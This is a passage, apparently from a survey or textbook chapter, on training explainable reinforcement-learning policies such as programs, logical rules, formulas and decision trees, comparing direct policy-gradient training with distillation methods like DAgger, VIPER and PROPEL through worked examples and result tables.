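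Training alternates between updating the numbers in the tests and controllers and updating the weights on the options, using TRPO for both. At the end, the method keeps the highest-weighted option at each choice and trains the numbers in the remaining program further.

Qiu and Zhu compared neural networks with programs that switch between linear controllers, training each for three million steps. They averaged the scores over three runs.

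| Task | Program | Network | Network's training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 340 | 335 | TRPO |
| Pendulum | −144 | −146 | TRPO |
| Bipedal walker | 274 | 287 | TRPO |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,634 | Soft actor-critic |
| Walker | 5,178 | 4,752 | Soft actor-critic |
| Ant | 5,680 | 5,786 | Soft actor-critic |
| Cheetah | 10,773 | 14,627 | Soft actor-critic |
| Humanoid | 5,737 | 5,521 | Soft actor-critic |

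The programs score within 5% of the networks or beat them on every task except Cheetah, where they score 26% lower. Their Cheetah score is still well above 6,722, the best score for a single linear rule found by random search. The two scores may come from different simulation software, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using several linear rules reduces the representation loss on this task.

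This method is model-free and trains the policy directly, without using a neural policy. But the resulting programs can be hard to read. On Hopper, a program with three branches would contain 132 numbers: 36 in each controller and 12 in each of the two tests. On Humanoid, a single controller has thousands of numbers.

### The printed program and the one that runs

Each test in this table's programs also blends its two branches instead of choosing one, like a node in a soft tree, and Qiu and Zhu keep the blend in the final program. At $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.02$, the sum in the MountainCar test is −1.73, so the first branch has a weight of 0.15. The force is $0.15 \times 0.92 - 0.85 \times 0.95 = -0.67$, whereas a literal reading of the printed program gives −0.95. With the car at rest at the same position, the blended program pushes right with a force of 0.35, compared with 0.92 on a literal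 reading.

Qiu and Zhu summarise the policy as pushing in the direction of motion, which is nearly right. At $x = -0.5$, the push changes direction at a velocity of −0.0065, so a car rolling slowly to the left still gets a push to the right. The program scored above 90 in every episode they ran. Its blend is easy to work out by hand because the program contains only one test. But in a longer program, every controller contributes to every action, as in a soft tree.

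Other controllers can make a program shorter. For the pendulum, Qiu and Zhu allowed PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and correct an error using its current size, its recent sum and its rate of change. They could not solve the task with a single PID controller. The learned program uses one test, applying a constant torque while the pendulum hangs down and switching to a PID controller once it is near the top.

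### Programs that call neural networks

Qiu and Zhu's harder tasks required more than linear controllers. In one of them, a four-legged robot has to reach one of three goals in a cross-shaped maze. The program can call four skills, which move the robot up, down, left or right on the map. It blends their motor commands in fixed proportions:

- If the first test holds: 95% up, 5% left.
- Otherwise, if the second test holds: 95% left, 5% right.
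- Otherwise: 13% down, 87% right.

Each test is a weighted sum of six quantities, including the positions of the robot and the goal. The program that chooses between skills is easy to follow, but each skill is a neural network that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand for a million steps. Each network has two layers of 256 units and more than 65,000 weights. A person can see why the robot turns right at the junction but not why it moves a particular leg, so this is not an explainable policy in the sense used here.

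The skills also account for most of the performance. The table shows how far the robot or object ended from the goal, as a fraction of its starting distance, averaged over ten runs. The recurrent network in the last column blends the same skills as the program.

| Task | Program with skills | Program with linear controllers | Recurrent network with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped maze | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
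| Random goal | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Hurdles | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

One learned program for the hurdles is "95% run forward, 5% jump", with no tests. The printed program for pushing an object has three branches, but only the first is ever active. As with SYMPOL's trees, the training objective does not remove parts that make no difference.

Training many programs at once wasted little experience. On three of the four tasks, the search and the final training together took fewer steps than training the chosen program from scratch. In the maze, they took 8 million steps, compared with 4 million from scratch. Training from scratch, however, requires knowing in advance which structure to use.

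### Pushing the mixture towards one program

Keeping only the options with the largest weights discards what the others contributed. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) reran Qiu and Zhu's method and found that this conversion cut the return from 250 to −849 on the hurdles and from 363 to −506 in the maze. Further training did not make up the loss on either task.

Qiu and Zhu had reported that their extracted programs recovered the mixture's performance. The results probably disagree because Hu and colleagues' conversion also replaces the sigmoids with hard thresholds, whereas Qiu and Zhu left the tests soft.

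DiPRL, Hu and colleagues' own method, makes the mixture settle on one program during training. Let $p_d$ be the weight on the program of depth $d$. The spread of these weights is their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d,$$

which is zero when one program has all the weight. DiPRL subtracts $\alpha(H-\bar H)$ from the policy-gradient objective, where $\bar H$ is a small target, and adjusts $\alpha$ automatically. The pressure is low at first, so that the method can try different structures, and increases later. With a fixed $\alpha$, no single value worked well on all tasks.

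If two programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 and conversion deletes 40% of the mixture. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 and conversion deletes 1%. Hu and colleagues proved that the deleted share is at most $1-e^{-H}$ and that the return changes by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\,\big(1-e^{-H}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in value between the deleted and the retained parts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so even a small deleted share can be expensive. The bound also covers only the choice of structure. It says nothing about the return lost by hardening the tests, and the entropy term does not push the tests to become harder.

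The table compares the converted programs with a PPO network, averaged over three runs. MountainCar here is the version with three actions.

| Task | PPO network | Qiu and Zhu's method, converted | The same, after further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −86.6 | −89.4 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| Door and key | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
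| Lunar Lander | 283.1 | 239.9 | 257.2 | 260.2 |
| Hurdles | −780.4 | −848.8 | −443.8 | 723.9 |
| Pushing an object | −87.1 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| Cross-shaped maze | −657.0 | −506.3 | −223.6 | 220.3 |

DiPRL matches the network on one of the first five tasks and scores slightly lower on the other four. In MountainCar, for example, the car needs about 12 more steps. The network is a weak baseline on the last three tasks because PPO hardly learned to solve them. In the maze, DiPRL still earned 143 points less than Qiu and Zhu's mixture did before conversion, so settling on one program lowers the score there.

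Hu and colleagues also ran DTSemNet, the oblique-tree method with an exact gradient, using its default settings. It scored 327 on CartPole, where Panda and colleagues had reported 500, and failed completely on MountainCar. Some of DiPRL's lead over other readable policies may therefore come from differences in tuning.

The choice of structure is narrower than the phrase "program search" suggests. In this grammar, only the last branch can grow, so the depth determines the whole structure. With Hu and colleagues' maximum depth of 6, there are just six structures, with between zero and five tests. Their CartPole program has one:

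- If $-0.16 - 0.31x - 2.1\dot x - 6.6\varphi - 2.3\dot\varphi > 0$, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

Here $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\varphi$ and $\dot\varphi$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.05 radians to the left and everything else is zero, the sum is $-0.16 + 0.33 = 0.17$, so the cart moves left, back under the pole. The program earns a perfect score, but it is a linear rule, because it uses a single weighted test to pick one of two actions. CartPole therefore gives no evidence that programs can do anything linear rules can't.

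The grammar also has no loops or memory, and Hu and colleagues have not tested whether people find the programs easier to understand.

### Reading a program off a small network

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train a ReLU network with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and translate it into equivalent if-then-else rules. This works because each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum. The conditions check which sums are positive, and in each case the network reduces to a linear rule.

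Take a made-up MountainCar network with one hidden unit:

$$\text{force} = -0.9 + 1.5\,\max(0,\ 100v + 1).$$

The network can be written as the program "if $100v + 1 > 0$, push with a force of $150v + 0.6$; otherwise, push with −0.9". The two are the same function, so nothing is lost in conversion. If the network is tiny, this procedure trains an explainable policy directly, whereas distillation trains a program to imitate a separate network.

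The number of branches grows quickly with the number of units. With two features, each unit in a single hidden layer splits the state space along one line, so 64 units can create up to 2,081 regions, each with its own linear rule. Orfanos and Lelis report short and effective programs on several control problems.

### Weights on logical rules

A logical rule can refer to objects and how they relate, such as "if an enemy is close, jump". To train such rules with a policy gradient, one can give each rule a weight and score each action by the rules that recommend it. Suppose a game has two rules, "jump if an enemy is close" with a weight of 2 and "go right if the key is to the right" with a weight of 1. In the current frame, the first condition is true to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 1. Multiplying weight by degree gives scores of 1.8 for jumping and 1 for going right, and a softmax turns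 these into a probability of 0.69 for jumping. The derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to the first weight is $0.9 \times (1-0.69) = 0.28$, so if jumping turned out well, the update increases that weight.

With a fixed set of rules, the policy is a linear softmax policy whose features are the truth values of the rules' conditions, so it has the same advantages in training as other linear policies. Its representation loss depends on whether the set contains the right rules, which a person or a separate search has to supply.

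In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) used policy gradients to learn policies in first-order logic, whose rules can apply to any object of a given kind. They reported nearly optimal policies on small cliff-walking and block-stacking tasks, where the program receives the facts directly. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a reasoning module with neural learning, can start from prior symbolic knowledge, and extracts the learned rules afterwards.

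When the input is a game image, the agent has to detect objects such as enemies and keys before it can apply rules about them. If a neural network does the detection, only the step from objects to actions is readable. A person can confirm that the agent jumps when an enemy is close, but if the network misses the enemy, the agent walks into it even though the rule is sensible.

*ReShap* works without named objects. It first trains a neural policy on the game with PPO, A2C or DQN. A convolutional network compresses four stacked frames into 16 numbers. ReShap then records 1,000 episodes and fits a tree or a linear model that predicts the policy's actions from these numbers. PPO and A2C use policy gradients, but only to train the neural policy, so ReShap is a distillation method.

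The 16 numbers have no assigned meaning, so a test such as "feature 7 is above 0.3" fails Lipton's requirement that each input make sense on its own. The convolutional network also has to keep running to compute them. Trees generally did better than linear models, but high agreement with the original policy doesn't always show that a surrogate is good. On Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the A2C policy always took the same action, which any surrogate can copy perfectly.

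### A network that writes formulas

A policy gradient can also train a neural network to write formulas. The gradient then changes the network, not the formula itself. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses this approach to find control policies. It builds on a method for fitting formulas to data, which *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail.

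The network writes a formula one symbol at a time, choosing from a list such as $+$, $-$, $\times$, $\div$, $\sin$, $\log$, the input features and constants. Each operator comes before the things it acts on, so the MountainCar formula $v/(|v|+0.01)$ becomes the sequence "$\div$, $v$, $+$, absolute value, $v$, 0.01". At each step the network assigns a probability to every symbol in the list. The probability of the formula is the product of the six chosen symbols' probabilities, and its logarithm can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights.

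A formula's score is the return it gets when run as the policy. The user will keep only the best formula and discard the network, but the ordinary policy gradient maximises the average return of all the formulas the network generates. Suppose one network always generates formulas with a return of 50, while another generates formulas with a return of 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 50 and 10, so the ordinary objective ranks the first network higher, even though the second has found a better policy.

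Petersen and colleagues therefore maximise the average over only the best fraction $\epsilon$ of formulas:

$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\ \big|\ R(\tau) \ge R_\epsilon(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a formula, $R(\tau)$ is its score, and $R_\epsilon$ is the score that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the formulas reach. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two networks in the example score 50 and 100, so the objective now prefers the second. The update, as Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Exploration in Policy Gradient Search*, write it, uses only the $K$ best formulas in a batch:

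$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{risk}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R(\tau_k) - R_\epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_k).$$

This method is called the risk-seeking policy gradient. "Risk-seeking" describes the search for formulas, and the resulting policy need not take risks. If the scores are noisy, as when episodes start in random states, a mediocre formula may reach the top group by luck, so each formula needs enough episodes for a reliable average.

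The length and form of the formulas are easy to limit. Petersen and colleagues set the probability of any forbidden symbol to zero as the network generates a formula. They allowed formulas of 4 to 30 symbols and ruled out expressions such as $\sin(x+\cos x)$, which rarely occur in science.

Without further guidance, the network tends to generate formulas as long as the limit allows. An operator with two arguments, such as $+$, adds one more gap to fill, while a feature or constant closes one. If these are equally likely, the number of open gaps doesn't shrink on average, and the expected length of a formula is infinite. The network may also settle on a first symbol early in training and never try the others. Landajuela and colleagues discouraged both tendencies and tested the changes on 12 standard problems of recovering a known formula from data. The success rate rose from 83.8% to 88.4%,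 and the average formula length fell from 19.9 symbols to 14.1. The search improved, but because these are regression problems, the results don't measure how much return a policy would gain.

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* reports that its formulas had a better average rank and a higher average normalised return than seven neural methods across eight control tasks. When a task has a single action, such as one force, the method trains an explainable policy directly. The network that writes the formulas never observes the environment or chooses actions. When a task has several actions, as with a robot that has more than one motor, the method starts from a trained neural policy and replaces its outputs with formulas one at a time.

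In the sparse polynomial policies described earlier, the gradient acts directly on the coefficients. This makes better use of each episode, but the designer must list every possible term in advance. A network that writes formulas can nest operations in ways the designer didn't list, but scoring each formula requires running whole episodes.

Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, combine a neural policy with formulas in yet another way. A basic policy gradient trains the neural policy. At intervals, genetic programming, which evolves a population of formulas by mutating and recombining them, fits a formula to the network's action probabilities. For part of the training, the formula chooses the actions, and the update corrects for this by weighting each step by

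$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{formula}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the network pushes right with probability 0.6 and the formula with probability 0.8, a push to the right gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This correction becomes noisy when the two policies differ a lot.

Dutta and colleagues report that S-REINFORCE earns higher rewards than the basic policy gradient. But the gradient improves only the network, and the formula is fitted to match the network's probabilities, not to earn a high return. In effect, S-REINFORCE distills the network while it is still learning, so the formula can perform worse than the network, as with any other imitation.

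### Searching for programs without a gradient

The same three researchers who developed DiPRL also wrote a program-search method that uses no policy gradient. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply it to job shop scheduling, where each job is a sequence of operations on particular machines and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their method, ProRL, learns a program that decides which of five traditional scheduling rules to apply next. One of the learned programs is:

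- If $1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if $-1.11 - 0.24\,LD + 1.66\,AM + 1.35\,AO - 1.98\,JD + 1.46\,ST > 0$, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, choose the operation with the shortest processing time.

$AM$ and $AO$ are the shares of machines and operations currently available. The other three features measure how evenly the load is spread across machines ($LD$), how evenly the remaining time is spread across jobs ($JD$), and the balance of the shortest remaining operations ($ST$).

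ProRL starts with a random program and creates variants by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar, or by swapping one scheduling rule for another. It tunes each variant's numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the return of untried settings from those already tried and tests the most promising one next. It then keeps the best program and repeats.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues used PPO to train a network that chooses between the same five rules. The table shows how much longer the schedules take than the best known ones. CP-SAT is a conventional solver that had an hour for each problem.

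| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO network | ProRL | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

ProRL beat the network in all 16 groups of problems in the main comparison. With 100 episodes, it did better than the network did with 10,000. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard for PPO's critic to estimate the value of earlier decisions. ProRL uses only the total return of each episode, so it doesn't have this problem.

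The comparison changes both the policy class and the training method, so it cannot show that policy gradients are worse at training programs. Training the same programs with DiPRL would test this directly, and Hu and colleagues name scheduling as a next step for that method. ProRL and the network also trained separately on each problem, so their scores measure how well they can optimise a known schedule. Networks that build whole schedules instead of choosing between rules are stronger baselines, and one did better than ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups.

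A theorem in the same paper bounds the representation loss by a quantity that shrinks as $c^d$, where $d$ is the program's depth and $c$ is a constant below 1. The bound guarantees little for ProRL, which limits programs to a depth of 4. The theorem assumes that every test shrinks the regions on both sides by the factor $c$, but with five features, four tests that each halve the range of a different feature reduce a region's diameter by only 37%.

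Language models can replace random mutation as the source of new programs. Max Liu and colleagues (2025) used one to guide a search for policies in Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Such a search needs no policy gradient, because candidates can be selected by return alone, and the finished program can run without the language model. ProRL's lead over PPO after 100 episodes suggests that selecting by return can work well even when the candidates come from random changes. A language model may need fewer attempts, but it also brings in outside knowledge. Its training data probably included solutions to CartPole and MountainCar, so a good program for either task would not show that the method can learn an unfamiliar task from interaction alone.

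## Direct training compared with copying a neural network

Distillation needs no gradient for the tree or program, because an ordinary fitting algorithm trains it to copy a neural network, called the expert.

### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest way to copy the expert is behaviour cloning. The expert plays some episodes, and every recorded step becomes a training example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. These examples cover only the states the expert visits, so one wrong action can put the tree in a state it has no examples for, which leads to more mistakes.

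Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step incurs a penalty of at most 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the copy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With 500 steps and 1% disagreement, this bound is 2,500. The penalty for an entire episode can't exceed 500, so the bound guarantees nothing.

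Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop:

1. The expert plays, and the algorithm fits a first policy to its actions.
2. The fitted policy plays, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy.
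4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, it keeps the policy that did best in validation.

Labelling is tedious for a human expert but takes a network almost no time. The performance loss is now at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error on the collected states and $u$ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the bound in the example is 15. If one wrong push can ruin the whole episode, $u$ is 500 and the bound is 2,500 again.

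The loop can make a large difference, as it did for the copied trees on Lunar Lander in the ICCT experiments. But the proof doesn't apply to trees, because it requires a convex loss (one where every local minimum is also a global minimum), and the loss in tree fitting isn't convex.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all mistakes equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state the weight

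$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the expert's expected returns. The weight is the return lost by taking the worst action once and then following the expert. VIPER resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights and fits the tree to the result.

Suppose a CartPole expert predicts that it will keep the pole up for another 150 steps. The wrong push might shorten that by half a step when the pole is nearly upright, and by 149 steps when it is about to fall. The second state then counts about 300 times as much, so a small tree will use its few tests on states like it.

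On the Atari game Pong, with a short list of features in place of the screen image, the weighting greatly reduced the size of tree needed for a given score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The advantage may hold only for large trees. When Marton and colleagues limited tree depth to 8, VIPER scored 480 on CartPole and −169 on Lunar Lander, while trees distilled without the weights scored 476 and −150.

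A network trained with a policy gradient has no $Q$, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. The weight is 4.6 when two actions have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.4 when they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It measures how strongly the probabilities favor one action, which may not match how much a mistake would reduce the total reward.

### The best copy may be a poor policy

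An example from the VIPER paper shows that agreement with the expert can be a misleading measure of a policy. In a version with specific numbers added, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 squares. A side exit eight squares to the left is worth 30 points, the right-hand end is worth 29.5, and the left-hand end is worth nothing. The expert walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left differs from the expert in only one of the ten squares it passes through, but it misses the exit and earns 0. A policy that always goes right differs in nine of its ten squares and earns 29.5.

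Bastani and colleagues prove that penalising each policy for the actions it actually takes ranks the policies correctly. VIPER instead bases its weights on the worst possible action. In this corridor, trying to step down where there is no exit ends the episode with no reward, so every square between the two ends gets a weight of 30, and "always go left" still scores better on the weighted count of mistakes.

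Kohler and colleagues give an even smaller example on their four-cell grid. The best one-test tree goes right if $x \le 1$ and down otherwise. Once the agent is at the goal, all four actions earn the same reward, so the expert's choice there is arbitrary. If Q-learning breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the expert usually goes left at the goal. It then uses three different actions, and a tree with two leaves can copy only two of them. One possible result is "if $x \le 1$ go right, otherwise go left", which moves back and forth along the top row forever and earns about half the return of the best tree.

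When Q-learning broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree. With exact values, VIPER would give the goal cell a weight of zero, so tie-breaking would not matter. It probably mattered here because the values were learned estimates.

Copying can also waste tests on details that don't affect the return, as in the 3D navigation task of Vos and Verwer.

### Why copying often works anyway

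Fitting a tree to labelled examples is a standard problem with reliable algorithms. A bad tree also does less harm in copying than in direct training, where the next update depends on the experience the tree collects. In DAgger, the expert's labels stay correct however badly the tree plays.

Bastani and colleagues build on work in supervised learning which suggests that large networks outperform simple models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better functions. If the same holds for policies, the representation loss is small, and copying a trained network can avoid the optimisation loss.

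Kohler and colleagues' CartPole experiment fits this view. Depth-2 trees that copied a network typically scored about 185 out of 200, and the best scored 200. The best version of training by asking questions averaged 139. The copied trees were also nearly identical from run to run, often differing only in the threshold at the top. The experiment did not include SYMPOL or DTPO.

### SYMPOL against distilled trees

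Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees that copy a PPO network.

| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous force | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Empty room | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
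| Door and key | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Gap in lava, small grid | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Gap in lava, larger grid | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Lava strips | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL did better than the deeper copies on five tasks, by a wide margin on Pendulum and Lunar Lander. The deeper copies matched or slightly beat it on the other five. The copies were also much larger, averaging 292 nodes on the first five tasks compared with about 50 for SYMPOL.

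The paper measures the conversion loss with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. Here the two scores are the trained model's validation score and the final tree's test score. Values above 0.8 count as large. The averages over the first five tasks were 3.4 for copies of depth 5, 2.5 for copies of depth 8, 3.1 for soft trees hardened after training, and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

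Most of the average effect comes from Pendulum and Lunar Lander. On MountainCar, the copies did slightly better than the network. Dividing by the spread also makes a smaller loss look larger on Lunar Lander, where the deeper copies lost less return than the shallower ones (406 points against 453) but have a higher $d$ (8.2 against 4.8).

SYMPOL has no conversion loss, so its $d$ reflects only the difference between validation and test scores, which was 0.4 on Lunar Lander, 0.5 on Pendulum and −1.0 on MountainCar. These differences mostly cancel in the average. The returns in the table are a better basis than $d$ for choosing between the methods.

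### DTPO against VIPER

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* compares DTPO with VIPER, which copied a DQN. Both kinds of tree had at most 16 leaves. Nine of the 17 tasks are below.

| Task | DTPO | VIPER | VIPER's expert (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493.8 | 367.1 | 305.6 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −628.5 | −207.5 | −153.8 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
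| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Inventory | 8,606 | 9,659 | 9,658 |
| 3D navigation (made easier) | 49.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer network, tree | 5,412 | 4,843 | 4,840 |
| Tiger and antelope | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven. Vos and Verwer suggest that VIPER does well on tasks that suit Q-learning and DTPO on tasks that suit policy gradients. This pattern holds on 11 of the 17 tasks, judging by whether the DQN or a PPO network did better on each.

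The expert's quality explains the largest failures. The DQN learned nothing in 3D navigation, and neither did its copy. PPO learned this task well. VIPER can copy a PPO network by using its log-probabilities, but the paper did not test VIPER with a PPO expert. The failures are therefore evidence against relying on one kind of expert, not against distillation in general.

The result was different for tic-tac-toe, where the expert was almost perfect but its copy scored only 0.67. DTPO found a tree with the same size limit that scored 0.86, so a good small tree existed that imitation did not find.

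### Why the papers disagree

The two comparisons give opposite results on Pendulum. Marton and colleagues' copies, with up to 256 leaves, scored −854, while VIPER's, with at most 16, scored −207. Tree size cannot explain this, because the smaller trees did better. But VIPER's tree only had to choose between full torque to the left and full torque to the right, while Marton and colleagues' trees had to predict an exact torque.

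Copying can work even with exact torques. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied a PPO network that scored −174 into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, which averaged −207. So Marton and colleagues' copies probably scored −854 because they had fewer leaves or because of how they were made, not because of a general limit of distillation.

VIPER's score on CartPole depends heavily on the expert and on the version of the task. It scored 367 out of 500 with an expert that scored 306, and 480 with a perfect expert. Bastani and colleagues reported a perfect score for a decision tree with a single test, but their episodes ended after 200 steps.

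Tuning also affects the comparison. Marton and colleagues tuned both SYMPOL and the network. The copies benefited from the tuned network, but the paper reports only two tree depths for the copying step. In the DTPO paper, VIPER scored 444 on CartPole swing-up and DTPO scored 414, averaged over three runs with 16 leaves each. DTPO scored higher at the same size in a second experiment, which gave it larger batches and reported the best of six runs.

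Experience was not the deciding factor there. VIPER used about 14.7 million steps, including the expert's training, and DTPO used 15 million.

The comparisons support Kohler and colleagues' recommendation to use imitation when a good expert is available and the tree has enough leaves to copy it. They support imitation less for very small trees, where it matters most which of the expert's actions the tree fails to copy.

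### Pruning a copied tree

A copy that needs many leaves can be cut down afterwards. Ringer and Tokic first distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On seven of ten tasks, the tree scored about as well as the network it copied. On one version of Lunar Lander, it scored 233 against the network's 149. On the two hardest robots, the return fell by about half, from 8,898 to 5,023 on Cheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on Walker. The best linear rule from random search beat the tree on Cheetah, though on older simulation software, so a tree with constant leaves is probably a poor type of policy for this robot.

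Their pruning method counts how often the agent visits each node and removes the least-visited ones in batches. Some rarely visited nodes are essential, such as those that catch a falling pole, so the method reruns the policy after each cut. It accepts the new tree only if the return is at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\big),$$

where $R_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous tree's return, $R_{\text{base}}$ the original tree's, $\Delta$ the largest drop allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ an absolute floor. Say the original return is 240, $\Delta$ is 24 and $\Phi$ is 120. If the previous tree scored 200, the next must score at least 176. Small losses can therefore add up over many cuts, but never past 120. If the method rejects a batch, it splits the batch in half and tries again, to find the nodes that matter.

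On Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, where the expert scored 262, the results were:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves. It also did better than the 126-leaf tree it was pruned from, though part of that improvement may be luck, because returns varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations from about 90 to 160. Unlike the original copying, this pruning uses the return to decide what to keep, so it is a simple form of direct optimisation.

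### Gradient steps followed by imitation

PROPEL, from Verma and colleagues, combines the two approaches more fully. Its predecessor NDPS, from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, chooses the structure of a program and then fills in the numbers that make it act as much as possible like a fixed network. PROPEL keeps improving the expert as well. Each round has two steps:

1. Keep the current program $\pi$ fixed and train a neural correction $f$ with a policy gradient. The agent acts with $\pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ is small.
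2. Use DAgger to fit a new program to this combined policy.

If the program pushes a car with a force of 0.5 and the network learns to add 0.2 in some states, the next program is fitted to produce 0.7 in those states. The gradient never has to pass through the program.

Verma and colleagues prove that, after $N$ rounds, the average expected cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program in the class by at most the order of

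$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \epsilon} + \beta.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient, $\beta$ its bias, and $\epsilon$ the error in fitting the program. Errors don't accumulate across rounds, but they don't vanish either. With $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expression stays at or above 0.1 however long training runs.

The proof assumes that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which rules out local minima that aren't global. Bhandari and Russo's two-state task violates this assumption because its cost is highest in the middle and lower at both ends. The class of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues achieve this in theory by choosing at random among several programs, but a person would then have to read all of them. The guarantee compares the result with the best program in the class, so it doesn't cover representation loss.

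They tested PROPEL in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They trained the network with DDPG, a forerunner of TD3. The table shows median lap times in seconds over 25 runs, with "crash" where more than half the runs failed to finish a lap.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL, program | PROPEL, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.9 | 78.8 | 108.3 | 83.6 | 93.7 | 78.3 |
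| E-Road | 322.6 | 89.7 | 126.8 | 87.5 | 119.2 | 79.4 |
| Aalborg | 244.2 | 101.1 | 163.3 | 110.6 | 147.3 | 109.8 |
| Ruudskogen | 340.3 | crash | crash | crash | 124.6 | 118.8 |
| Alpine-2 | 402.9 | crash | crash | crash | 256.6 | 236.0 |

One of the learned programs controls the accelerator with a single test. A PID controller aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.45 if the car is within 0.011 of the centre line, and 0.39 otherwise.

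PROPEL's programs were faster than those of NDPS, and its trees faster than VIPER's, on every track where both finished. They also crashed less often. NDPS and VIPER failed in exactly the same share of runs as the network they copied, from 24% to 92% depending on the track, while PROPEL's programs failed in 4% to 16%.

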